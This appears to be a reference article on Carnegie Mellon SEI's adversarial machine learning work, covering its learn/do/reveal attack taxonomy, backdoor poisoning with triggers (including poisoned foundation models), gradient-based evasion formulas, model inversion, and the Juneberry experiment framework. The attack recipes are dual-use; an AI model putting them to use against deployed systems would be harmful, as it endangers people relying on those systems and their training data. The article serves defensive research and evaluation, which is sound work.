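# Adversarial machine learning research and the Juneberry tool at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

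## The institute, its research aims and its classification of attacks

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It works on software engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, mostly for the US Department of Defense. Its AI work includes adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning models and of defenses against them. SEI researchers classify these attacks by whether they make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. They applied that classification in a project named "Train, but Verify", which also led to Juneberry, an open-source tool for running and repeating machine learning experiments.

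### Who pays, and for what

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) received its charter in 1984, according to its *SEI Overview* (2023), and began operating in early 1985, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. It is a federally funded research and development center, a type of nonprofit partnership that does research for the US government. The Department of Defense sponsors ten of these centers, and the institute's *About the SEI* describes the SEI as the only one that can also work with organizations outside the department.

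In June 2025 the department renewed the university's contract to run the institute for another five years. Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, told staff that the award has a ceiling of $1.5 billion and that the institute had 675 employees. The ceiling covers all of the SEI's work, and actual spending may be lower.

The aim of "robust and secure" AI comes from an initiative with a different sponsor, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In October 2020 the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead this national effort to turn AI engineering into a discipline, with money and guidance from the office. The initiative responded to the complaint that developers often deployed AI systems fast and that the results were hard to replicate, verify and validate. Matt Gaston, then director of the SEI's Emerging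 Technology Center, named the goals as "scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered AI".

The SEI wrote a white paper on each goal. *Robust and Secure AI* (January 2021), by Barmer, Dzombak, Gaston and colleagues, covers testing and analyzing AI systems, making components and whole systems more robust, and designing for the security problems of modern AI (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*). The SEI defines robust and secure AI systems as ones that "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat" (Gaston, 2021, *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*).

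Uncertainty and threat are different problems. Uncertainty comes from conditions such as fog, worn paint or a new camera, and engineers can estimate its effect by collecting more pictures taken in those conditions and counting the errors. A threat is a person who deliberately looks for a picture that the model gets wrong. A model that labels 99 of 100 ordinary images correctly may still fail on nearly every image that an attacker has had time to alter, so robustness to uncertainty is poor evidence of robustness to threats.

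### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of the SEI's examples involve a classifier, a model that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score for each label. Developers train the model rather than write its rules for choosing a label. They collect training data, here images with the correct labels attached, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often millions of them) until its outputs match those labels.

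The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the output is for an input x with the correct label y when the parameters are θ. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number, that show how much the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training computes the gradient for the parameters, moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Many attacks use the gradient method from training, but change the input x instead of the parameters θ. The attacker holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to x, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse.

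### Learn, do, reveal

The classification, which SEI researchers also call the Beieler taxonomy, appears in the 2021 white paper. In a training course script, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) explained it with examples from the research literature.

**Learn.** An attacker can make a model learn the wrong thing by poisoning it, which means tampering with its training data or parameters so that it learns behavior the attacker can use later. The SEI's example is a traffic-sign classifier from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. The attacker adds training images of stop signs that carry a small mark, the trigger, and labels them "speed limit". Training lowers the loss on these images as it does on all the others, so the model learns to link the mark with the false label. It still labels unmarked stop signs correctly, so an accuracy test on clean images doesn't reveal the attack.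 Anyone who then puts the mark on a real stop sign can make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. If someone poisons a foundation model (a general model that others download and adapt) and posts it online, models built from it may respond to the same trigger.

**Do.** Here the training was clean and the attacker changes only the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that a model labeled correctly and added a faint pattern of noise. People still saw the same panda. The model's answer was "gibbon". The recipe for the altered image x′ is one line:

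x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and its sign gives the direction, up or down, in which changing each pixel raises the loss. Every pixel moves in that direction by the same small amount ε. No single change is visible, but their effects on the loss add up across the image's many thousands of pixels. The altered input is an adversarial example, and ε is its perturbation budget, the largest change that the tester or attacker permits. Researchers also call such attacks evasion.

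**Reveal** attacks extract information that a model's owner meant to keep private. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the outputs to build a copy, which is a concern for companies that sell access to a model but don't want to share the model itself. Model inversion recovers information about the training data. In the SEI's example, from work by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, the target is a model trained on faces. The attacker gives the model random noise and repeatedly changes the noise to raise the model's confidence, until it starts to look like a face. People who saw the reconstructed face could match it to the right person more than 80% of the time.

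That figure should be interpreted carefully, because the privacy risk from inversion depends on what the class represents. Inversion finds an input that the model scores highly for a class. If the class is one person, the input can resemble that person, which is a breach of privacy. Inverting a class such as "panda" produces at best a generic panda and exposes no particular photograph.

The first two classes are also harder to tell apart from outside than the examples suggest. The SEI's script opens with a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because somebody has put stickers on the sign. The attack belongs under "do" if the stickers work against a normally trained model, but under "learn" if they are a trigger planted through poisoned training data. A bystander would see the same accident either way, but only the second case calls for inspecting the training data, which testers often cannot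 do. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, an SEI paper on test methods, warned that testers struggle to know which vulnerabilities to look for when they lack details of where the training data came from.

### What counts as wrong: the comments to NIST

All three classes depend on the word "wrong", and SEI researchers had worked out a position on it a year before the white paper, in response to a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains cybersecurity standards for the civilian US government. The draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269), was open for public comment from October 30 to December 16, 2019. April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos replied for the institute in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, dated January 2020.

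Their main point was that a system is secure only relative to a security policy, a rule that the system must not break. Their hypothetical example was a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a thumbnail image of each one. If the model is installed at a door that requires a badge and a PIN, the policy is that nobody enters without both. Missing a person is then a security failure, and the saved thumbnails help with audits. If the same model is installed in a pharmacy to measure the queue, the policy is to protect the customers' identities. Saving thumbnails then violates the policy, while missing a person only makes the count less useful.

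Suppose that winter hats make the model miss people. At the door, this is a security problem because someone in a hat can follow an employee inside. In the pharmacy, it is a robustness problem because stores in cold regions get worse counts. Galyardt, Spring and VanHoudnos argued that the wearer's intent alone does not make the hat a security problem. Even a hat that an attacker has designed to defeat this particular model is only a robustness concern in the pharmacy, because it breaks no rule there.

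Turri and colleagues later made a similar argument about ordinary errors, whose importance can depend on the mission even when the model and its accuracy stay the same. A system that spots vehicles from overhead needs few false alarms on a short reconnaissance mission, where they would overwhelm a hurried analyst, but in long-term surveillance missed vehicles matter more.

The SEI also found that the draft defined targets too narrowly. A deployed system has more datasets than the training and test data researchers tend to think of. The SEI counted six, including benchmark data that operators use to check that the system still works. An attacker who corrupts the benchmark can make a working model look as if it is failing, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model look as if it is working, so that people go on trusting bad intelligence. The draft had a label only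 for the first attack. The SEI recommended that NIST review the taxonomy from the point of view of a system in operation, including its sensors and monitoring tools.

The SEI also objected that the draft defined poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples, and framed adversarial examples in a similar way. An attacker can also poison a system that groups unlabeled data, or push a system that predicts a quantity toward a bad number. Definitions that omit these cases may lead the owners of such systems to underestimate their risk, so the SEI asked NIST to mark which definitions apply to which kinds of system and to acknowledge the gaps. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the SEI's own teaching, since the traffic sign, the panda and the faces in the 2023 script all come from image recognition, though the words "learn", "do" and "reveal" are general enough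 to cover other systems.

The SEI's last recommendation was that NIST map the academic terms in its draft onto the cybersecurity definitions NIST already maintained. The draft used "attack" for a method, but cybersecurity specialists would call that tactics, techniques and procedures, and often reserve "attack" for an actual assault on a system. The draft also had no entry for "security policy" or for an adversary's goals and objectives.

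NIST (2025) now classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the type of data. The SEI's three classes are closest to the goals alone, which makes them easy to remember but rather limited as a guide for testing. For example, "do the wrong thing" describes the panda attack but omits that the attacker needed the model's gradient, which usually requires inside knowledge of the model. NIST's scheme covers this under the attacker's knowledge. The SEI had listed goals and objectives among the missing terms in 2020, but this overlap does not show that its comments prompted NIST to use the category. NIST described the terms in its preceding edition as consistent with the adversarial machine learning literature, whose usage the SEI had wanted to reconcile with that of cybersecurity.

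### Three demands on a test of robustness

In its 2023 script, the SEI said that few defenses had proved to work in general and that the field had become a race in which one group proposes a defense and another breaks it. The SEI therefore asked three things of anyone who tests whether a model is robust against attack.

The tester must first state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, realistic capabilities and knowledge of the system. Without one, "robust" has no definite meaning, since any image classifier fails if the attacker is allowed to replace the whole image. A threat model does not give the probability that anyone will attempt the attack. Turri and colleagues called estimating that probability an open problem for AI systems and suggested relying on expert judgment where numbers are lacking.

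The second demand is that the evaluation be adaptive. Each test should build on earlier ones and represent a motivated opponent, rather than repeat a standard attack that the defender already knows. This matters because an attack can only set an upper limit on how robust a model is. A model is robust on an input x, within budget ε, if it gives the right label for x + δ for *every* change δ no larger than ε. Testers can't try every δ, so they run an attack, which is a search for a harmful δ, and count how often it succeeds. A success proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failure can mean either that no harmful change exists or that the search was bad. If a fixed attack succeeds on 100 of 1,000 images, the defender can say that the model is robust on *at most* 90% of them, and a better attack might lower that figure to 5%.

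A defense can make a search for adversarial examples less effective without making the model safer. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few values before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient for the input is zero almost everywhere. The method from the panda example adds ε times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the original image and the model passes the test. But larger changes within the budget still cross the rounding thresholds, and some of them may still produce the wrong label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, or build the altered image against a different model and try it on the defended one, since adversarial examples often transfer between models.

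Lastly, the results must be reproducible. The SEI wanted testers to be skeptical of their own findings and to remove any dependence on special conditions that would prevent others from repeating the work. This seems to require that an independent team reach the same result, but the SEI does not specify whether the numbers must be identical or only statistically similar.

### From the Adversarial Machine Learning Lab to the Secure AI Lab

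According to the script, this research belongs to the Adversarial Machine Learning Lab, part of the AI Division that Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2021 with Gaston at its head. An undated job advertisement from the university calls it the AML Lab and describes its purpose as protecting AI systems from adversaries who try to make them "learn, do, or reveal something" they should not. The same sentence appears, with the name Secure AI Lab, in two of the university's other advertisements, *Senior Machine Learning Research Scientist* and *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, the latter from January 2026. The two labs' areas of work also match. They are very probably one group under a new name, although the advertisements do not mention a change.

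By January 2026, the lab had renamed its attack research area "Counter AI Research" in its job advertisements. The area now includes understanding how AI algorithms behave as well as finding new ways to subvert them. The other two areas are still the design and evaluation of defenses and the transfer of adversarial machine learning capabilities to government sponsors. Applicants must be able to obtain a security clearance, so some of the lab's results presumably never reach the public.

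## Train, but Verify: defending a model against manipulation and data leaks

"Train, but Verify" ran from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2022. Nathan VanHoudnos, one of the three SEI researchers behind the comments to NIST, led the project. The team included Jon Helland and Violet Turri from the SEI and three Carnegie Mellon professors, Lujo Bauer, Bryan Parno and Matt Fredrikson. Fredrikson had helped develop the attack that reconstructs faces from a trained model. The SEI built Juneberry to support the project's experiments.

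According to the SEI's *Research Review 2021* (2021), the project aimed to train models that enforce at least two security policies at once and to verify them by testing against "declarative, realistic threat models".

The defender has to uphold both policies because an attacker has to break only one. According to the SEI, most earlier work dealt with a single policy, either by training a model to enforce it or by training a second system to detect violations. That isn't enough for a Defense Department system that makes high-stakes decisions and was trained on sensitive data, because it must neither do the wrong thing when someone alters its input nor reveal its training data.

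There was already some evidence that defenses interfere with each other, so a developer might not be able to just add one for each policy. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, had found that a standard defense against altered inputs made it easier to extract recognizable images from a model. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, tried to work out which part of the defense causes this.

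### The attack, and training against it

The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while staying within the perturbation budget ε:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The panda attack attempts this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual stronger attack, takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label ỹ minimizes L(θ, x + δ, ỹ) instead.

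Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. In this basic version, the model trains only on altered images.

To see what this does to the model, Helland and VanHoudnos replaced the loss near x with a straight-line approximation, L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL. If the budget caps the change to each input value separately, the worst δ moves every value by ε in the direction of its slope. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, written ‖∇ₓL‖₁. Adversarial training is therefore approximately

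minimize over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + ε ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁ ]

Suppose an input has three values, the loss gradient is (0.2, −0.4, 0.1), and an attacker can change each value by at most 0.1. The worst change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by about 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.07. If training halves the gradient, the same change raises the loss by only about 0.035.

The ordinary loss puts the boundaries between classes in the right places, which the paper calls orientation. The penalty flattens the loss around the training images, which it calls smoothing. The approximation is good only for small ε, because a loss that is flat at x can become steep a short distance away. The defense that rounds pixel values is an extreme case. Its penalty would be zero almost everywhere, but attacks can still succeed. Full adversarial training actually searches for δ and can catch some of these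 cases.

TRADES, another defense that the paper analyzes, keeps accuracy and robustness apart:

minimize over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's list of scores for all the classes, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term uses the unaltered image. The second penalizes changes in the scores when the image changes, without using the correct label. D is zero, its minimum, when δ is zero, so the straight-line part of the approximation vanishes and the penalty grows with ε² and the square of the slopes. Halving the slopes, with the scores at x unchanged, cuts the penalty to about a quarter. This penalty also depends on the slopes of every class score, while the penalty above depends only on those of the loss for the correct label.

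A large β has an obvious danger, since a model that gives every image the same scores has a perfect second term.

### Eight models and the images that fooled them

Helland and VanHoudnos trained eight models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All were versions of the same network, ResNet-18, with the same random starting parameters, so the main difference was the training method:

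- Two had no effective defense. One used ordinary training. The other used defensive distillation, an older method that trains a second model on the softened scores of a first, and which attackers had already broken.
- Two used only the approximate penalties, one on the gradient and one derived from TRADES.
- Three trained on images altered by a real search: the one-step method, PGD and TRADES with β = 6.
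- The last used TRADES with β = 10,000, to see what happens when smoothing swamps everything else.

The training budget was 8/255 for the methods that used one, so each color value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by up to 8. The researchers tested the models with a 50-step PGD attack, using up to ten fresh starts per image, at budgets from 0 to 50/255. They plotted each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labeled correctly, as a curve. The two undefended models were the most accurate on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell quickly to zero under small changes. The models trained on attacked images started lower but declined slowly. TRADES was the most robust, closely followed by PGD and the one-step method. The approximate penalties fell between these two groups in robustness and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, so they were a poor substitute for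 running the attack. The β = 10,000 model labeled every image a ship, which made it completely robust but useless, so the researchers left it out of the curves.

They then removed the perturbation budget. Starting from random noise, they changed the image over 2,048 steps to make each model classify it as a chosen class. With the ordinary model, the images still looked mostly like noise, although a viewer who knew the target could make out a bird or a boat in some of them. Distillation gave slightly clearer patterns. The gradient penalty produced recognizable parts, such as tires, a bird's head and tail, antlers, and a mast above water. With the one-step method and PGD, whole objects appeared, and the paper singles out a dog, a deer and a truck as striking. The all-ship model gave nothing recognizable, which suggests that smoothing alone doesn't produce the effect.

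Helland and VanHoudnos concluded that smoothing and orientation together appear sufficient for recognizable images. They also suggested that more robust models produce more recognizable images, but their results only partly support this. TRADES was the most robust model, yet its images were less recognizable than those from PGD or the one-step method. The researchers thought β might need more careful tuning. They judged the images by eye, with no panel of viewers and no score, and used one network design, one dataset and one random seed.

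### Why a recognizable image might be a leak

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's 2015 model inversion attack maximizes f(x)[k], the score for a class k. This is equivalent to minimizing −log f(x)[k], the loss for the label k. Helland and VanHoudnos proved in an appendix that inversion is therefore a targeted attack with no limit on how much the input can change. The images they generated from noise are what a basic inversion attack would return.

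The 2015 attack recovered faces from simple models trained on a small set of images, which Mejia and colleagues put at 400 grayscale pictures. They found that the attack worked only for people whose pose and position hardly varied. When earlier researchers attacked deep networks trained on varied photographs, they got images with no recognizable meaning. These networks seemed to be protected by a weakness, because almost any starting image is close to a nonsense image that the model scores highly, and the search stops there. Adversarial training removes many of these nearby nonsense images. When Mejia and colleagues started from plain gray and searched for "bird", the search succeeded after 3 steps against an ordinary network but took 1,136 against an adversarially trained one, because it had to produce something more like a bird.

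Helland and VanHoudnos reported anecdotally that images generated to represent "horse" often included a rider, a detail that reveals more about the training data than a generic bird does. About 20% of the horse pictures in CIFAR-10 include a rider. Someone with the model's parameters but no access to the data could learn from the generated images that riders were common in it. If the training images were medical or military, a security policy might protect this kind of fact.

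The paper did not test this. It assumes that if a model yields recognizable patterns, some attack would break at least one policy in a practical system. That is plausible, but it leaves open which policy, and how much worse a robust model is than an ordinary one.

### What measurements of leakage found

Mejia and colleagues tried to measure the difference by finding the training image closest to each reconstruction and computing the distance between the two. The average was 82.4 for the adversarially trained network and 97.1 for an ordinary network of the same design, so the robust model's reconstructions were about 15% closer. This is fairly weak evidence, because they used each model's own internal features to choose the closest image. A third network's matches had an average similarity of 0.99 by this measure, yet its distance was the largest, at 132.5. The gap also depended on the attack,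 since a version that worked from coarse to fine detail greatly improved the images from ordinary models but did not improve those from the robust one.

Other studies looked at membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, attributed the greater risk of this attack in robust models partly to a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data, and partly to the larger influence of each training record. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, gave the intuition that a robust model learns to ignore small changes to its training images but is less stable on new images, and an attacker can use this difference to tell them apart.

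However, *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared several adversarial training methods on three datasets and found that the more robust models did not necessarily leak more. Increasing ε did make some individual images easier to identify as members of the training set.

Work from 2026 returned to inversion with much stronger attacks. Many images can fit the same output, so attackers now favor plausible ones by using what the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) calls an image prior. The prior is often a generator that already produces realistic faces. The attacker, who has full access to the target model, adjusts the generator's settings until the model recognizes the right person.

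Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three privacy defenses worked to the extent that they made face classifiers less robust. A formula based on accuracy, mostly accuracy under attack, predicted leakage with an R² of about 0.95. They argue that models use both patterns that people can see and patterns that people cannot, and that only the visible ones help to rebuild a face. To test this, they trained ten classifiers and rewarded half of them for relying on invisible patterns. The share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%.

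That is good causal evidence for the conflict, but it comes from making models weaker. Practically none of the models in the formula could withstand a budget of 8/255, so the researchers measured robustness at 0.0025 and below, which is less than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image (about 0.0039). These results give only limited support for extending the relationship to models with real adversarial training.

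Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested such models directly and found that the result depended on which classifier evaluated the reconstructions. The table gives the share of reconstructions that each classifier matched to the right person. The same attack produced all the images, and both classifiers evaluated the same ones.

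| Target model | FaceScrub, standard judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, standard judge | CelebA, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, smaller ε | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, larger ε | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy on both sets of faces when the usual judge scores the images, but to harm it badly when the judge has itself been adversarially trained. Smith and colleagues treated neither judge as the truth, but argued that the standard one misses visible facial structure. They may be right, but a robust judge may also score images made with a robust model's gradients more highly because the two models rely on similar features. A third measure, the distance to the real photographs in the feature space of a face recognition system, doesn't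 settle the question. A lower score means more leakage, and on FaceScrub the undefended model scored 0.806, between the two robust models at 0.758 and 0.849. Having people look at the faces would be a more convincing test.

The same paper also shows that testing against a fixed attack can easily make a defense look stronger than it is. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, its success rate against one privacy defense, NegLS, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. This is the privacy version of the problem that the SEI's demand for adaptive evaluation is meant to address. The stronger attacks also raised leakage from the undefended FaceScrub model to 96.9% by the standard judge, and from the robust models to 84.2% and 63.2%. Adversarial training clearly does not make the faces safe, but it remains uncertain whether it makes them less safe than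 no defense.

The right defense also depends on the attacker's access. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who sees only the model's final label and makes small changes to a query until the label flips. Its defense, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of each query and returns the most common answer. With high probability, the label provably stays the same within a certain distance of the query. This removes the signal the attacker needs, so robustness also protects privacy here. The attack's success rate against a face classifier fell from 73% to 4%, while a milder setting kept 98.4% accuracy and reduced the success rate to 21%. But the smoothing happens when the service answers a query, so an attacker with a copy of the model could skip it and attack the model directly. The conflict that Helland and VanHoudnos described concerns this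 second kind of attacker, so anyone writing a threat model for a real system has to specify which kind they mean.

### A certificate from the project's collaborators

Testing a model by attacking it gives only an upper limit on its robustness. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) provided a lower limit. The paper acknowledges the SEI's support under its Defense Department contract, and Klas Leino and Zifan Wang were students on "Train, but Verify".

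Their method calculates, for each class score, a limit K on how much it can change per unit of change in the input. It multiplies together the most that each layer of the network can stretch a change. The model then adds an extra answer, "not certified", with a score equal to the highest value of

runner-up's score + (K of the runner-up + K of the leader) × ε

among the competing classes. If the leading class still beats this, no change within the budget can overturn it. As an illustration, suppose the leader scores 5, the only rival scores 3, and both have K = 4. With ε = 0.2 the extra answer scores 3 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.6, so the label is certified. With ε = 0.3 it scores 5.4 and the model declines to answer. During training "not certified" always counts as wrong, which pushes the network toward smaller values of K.

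On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues certified correct answers for 58.4% of test images, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method that gives a firm guarantee. A PGD attack left 69.2% correct, so the true robust accuracy is between 58.4% and 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.0%, down from 85.7% with ordinary training. Checking the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, whereas randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. Smoothing certified more images, 64.2%, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

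The budget was small, limiting the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values) to 36/255. The limit of 8/255 per color value in Helland and VanHoudnos's experiments allows a change about twelve times as long.

This defense also works by smoothing, and Helland and VanHoudnos cited earlier work in which networks with limited slopes had recognizable gradients. It may therefore carry the same privacy risk. Leino and colleagues measured accuracy, robustness and computing requirements, but not how much of the training data an attacker could recover.

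## Juneberry: running and repeating machine learning experiments

Many findings about robustness and privacy come from comparing models trained in different ways. Helland and VanHoudnos, for example, trained eight networks and attacked each one at a range of budgets. Experiments like this involve many nearly identical runs, and a small error in one of them can look like the effect of a defense.

The perturbation budget is easy to misapply. A budget of 8/255 is meant for images whose color values run from 0 to 1. Many training programs first rescale these values, typically by subtracting the average and dividing by about 0.25, because networks learn more easily from numbers centered on zero. Changing a rescaled value by 8/255 changes the original value by only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255. If a researcher applies the budget before rescaling for one model and after rescaling for another, the attack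 on the second model is a quarter of the size. The second model will probably look far more robust, even if the two models are identical. The program gives no error message, and the accuracy figure looks plausible.

Two models can also differ because one was trained for longer, on a corrected copy of the data, or with a newer version of a software library.

### What the SEI built

*Research Review 2021* describes Juneberry as a framework that automates the training, evaluation and comparison of multiple models against multiple datasets, which reduces errors and improves reproducibility.

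Researchers who do this by hand often copy the script for an old model and edit it for the new one, so budgets and data versions can easily differ between models. Using the same code to load the images and score the answers for every model makes these mismatches much less likely, but a mistake in that code affects every model's results. If it set the attack budget to 2/255 for all eight models when the researchers thought it was 8/255, the ranking might still be right, but every model would look more robust than it is.

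Juneberry's purpose overlaps with that of general experiment trackers such as the open-source tool MLflow. To track experiments with MLflow, a researcher typically writes the training script, then adds commands that record each run's settings, scores and output files. Idowu, Osman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools* that engineers can also use such tools to trace a deployed model's behavior back to particular experiments when its performance drifts. They noted that little was known about how effective the tools are in practice.

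Trackers and Juneberry differ mostly in emphasis. A tracker records what a script did, while Juneberry is meant to carry out the training and evaluation as well. A tracker would record the two accuracy figures from the example above, but it would show the mismatched budgets only if the researcher had also logged where the script applied them.

### Fifteen models and sixty evaluations

Suppose a team wants to compare ordinary training with two defenses, PGD adversarial training and TRADES. Each training run depends on a random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images, among other things. With five seeds for each of the three methods, the team trains 3 × 5 = 15 models. It then tests each model on four datasets, for a total of 15 × 4 = 60 evaluations: ordinary photographs, foggy ones,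 photographs from a new camera, and attacked ones.

Only the method and the seed should vary. The network design, training images, training length, software versions, graphics processor type, test images and attack strength should all stay the same. Some settings need more thought, because a value that suits one method can make another perform worse. TRADES, for instance, has a weight, β, that ordinary training lacks. It would be fair to give every method the same number of trial runs for tuning, on images that the team doesn't use in the final test.

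The table gives invented results for the two defenses under attack, as the share of images each model still labels correctly.

| Seed | PGD | TRADES | TRADES minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 48.3% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 47.2% | −1.4 |
| 3 | 46.9% | 49.0% | +2.1 |
| 4 | 48.2% | 47.6% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 47.7% | 48.4% | +0.7 |
| Average | 47.7% | 48.1% | +0.4 |

A team that used only seed 3 would report that TRADES is better by 2.1 percentage points. With only seed 2, it would report that PGD is better by 1.4. The averages differ by 0.4 points, but the results for each method vary by about 0.7 points from seed to seed (their standard deviation). The standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

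√(0.72²/5 + 0.71²/5) ≈ 0.45 points

The gap is smaller than its own standard error, so these results give no good reason to prefer either defense.

More seeds would reduce the standard error, but slowly. The team would need about 25 seeds per method for a gap of 0.4 points to be twice its standard error, which means 75 models and 300 evaluations. That is a lot of computing for a difference that may not matter. The ordinary model needs much less care, since its accuracy under a strong attack would be close to zero whatever the seed.

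The comparison between methods depends on five training runs for each, so the 60 evaluations are not independent pieces of evidence. Testing a model on more datasets shows how it behaves under more conditions, but it does not add training runs.

Helland and VanHoudnos used a single seed for all eight of their models. The choice of seed could easily explain the narrow lead of TRADES over PGD, but the collapse of the undefended models under attack was too large to be explained that way.

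### Where the attacks come from

The SEI's description of Juneberry covers training, evaluation and comparison but does not mention generating attacks. It presents the framework as a way to organize tests, which can include attacks that other code produces.

The attacked photographs are harder to fit into such a plan than the foggy ones. Fog is the same for every model, so the team can save one set of foggy images and test all 15 models on it. Adversarial examples are made against a particular model. If the team attacks its first model, saves the altered images and runs the other 14 on them, it tests only whether the attack transfers to them. The first model will probably look the weakest because the attack was designed for it.

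The team therefore has to attack each model separately, and the fourth dataset becomes 15 different ones. Helland and VanHoudnos's attack can require 500 gradient calculations per image (50 steps from each of ten random starts). For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that is up to 5 million calculations per model at a single budget, or 75 million for all 15 models. The random starts also need a seed, which the team should record with the training seeds.

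Automation is less suited to the adaptive evaluation that the SEI demands. A framework makes it easy to run one standard attack on every model, but a defense such as pixel rounding can withstand that attack and fail against a better one. The team could run a growing collection of attacks on every model and count an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly under all of them, though someone would still have to invent the new attacks.

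### Identical results and similar results

Whether Juneberry improves "reproducibility" depends on what the word means. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) found that papers often leave the meaning unclear, and divided research on reproducibility into eight topic areas. The two meanings that matter most here are identical results, where repeating a run produces exactly the same value for every parameter, and statistically similar results, where new runs support the same conclusion.

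In *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Ahmed and Lofstead quote the National Information Standards Organization's definition of reproducibility, which requires "consistent results" from the same data, methods, code and conditions. They set a stricter standard for machine learning, the ability to regenerate a model precisely with identical accuracy. They also distinguish using a model from rebuilding it, because a saved model may give the same answer to the same image every time, but training it again produces a different model.

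Fixing the seed removes the most obvious source of variation, but not all of it. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (2022) traces some of the rest to the hardware and its software. <br>

Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it calculates at the same time, and the order in which it combines them can vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first but can grow as training repeats these sums. Even with every seed fixed, such effects can shift a model's accuracy by as much as 2.9%.

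*Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* describes auto-tuning as the other source of variation between runs. Libraries for graphics processors often contain several algorithms for the same operation, and by default they test these during a run and pick the fastest. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training neural networks, noise in these speed tests can lead to a different choice in the next run, even on the same machine. Users can turn the tests off, though training may be slower, and a separate setting makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms. Changing the processor or a software version may still change the results.

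*The Myth of Machine Learning Non-Reproducibility and Randomness* is an SEI blog post for people who buy and test AI systems. Andrew Mellinger, a senior software developer on "Train, but Verify", wrote it with SEI colleagues Daniel Justice, Marissa Connor, Shannon Gallagher and Tyler Brooks. It appeared shortly after the institute's list of its most-read posts of 2024. According to the SEI's blog index, *Machine Learning*, the post explores configurations that increase reproducibility and makes recommendations. PyTorch's settings support the idea in the title, since they let engineers control much of the randomness with some loss of speed.

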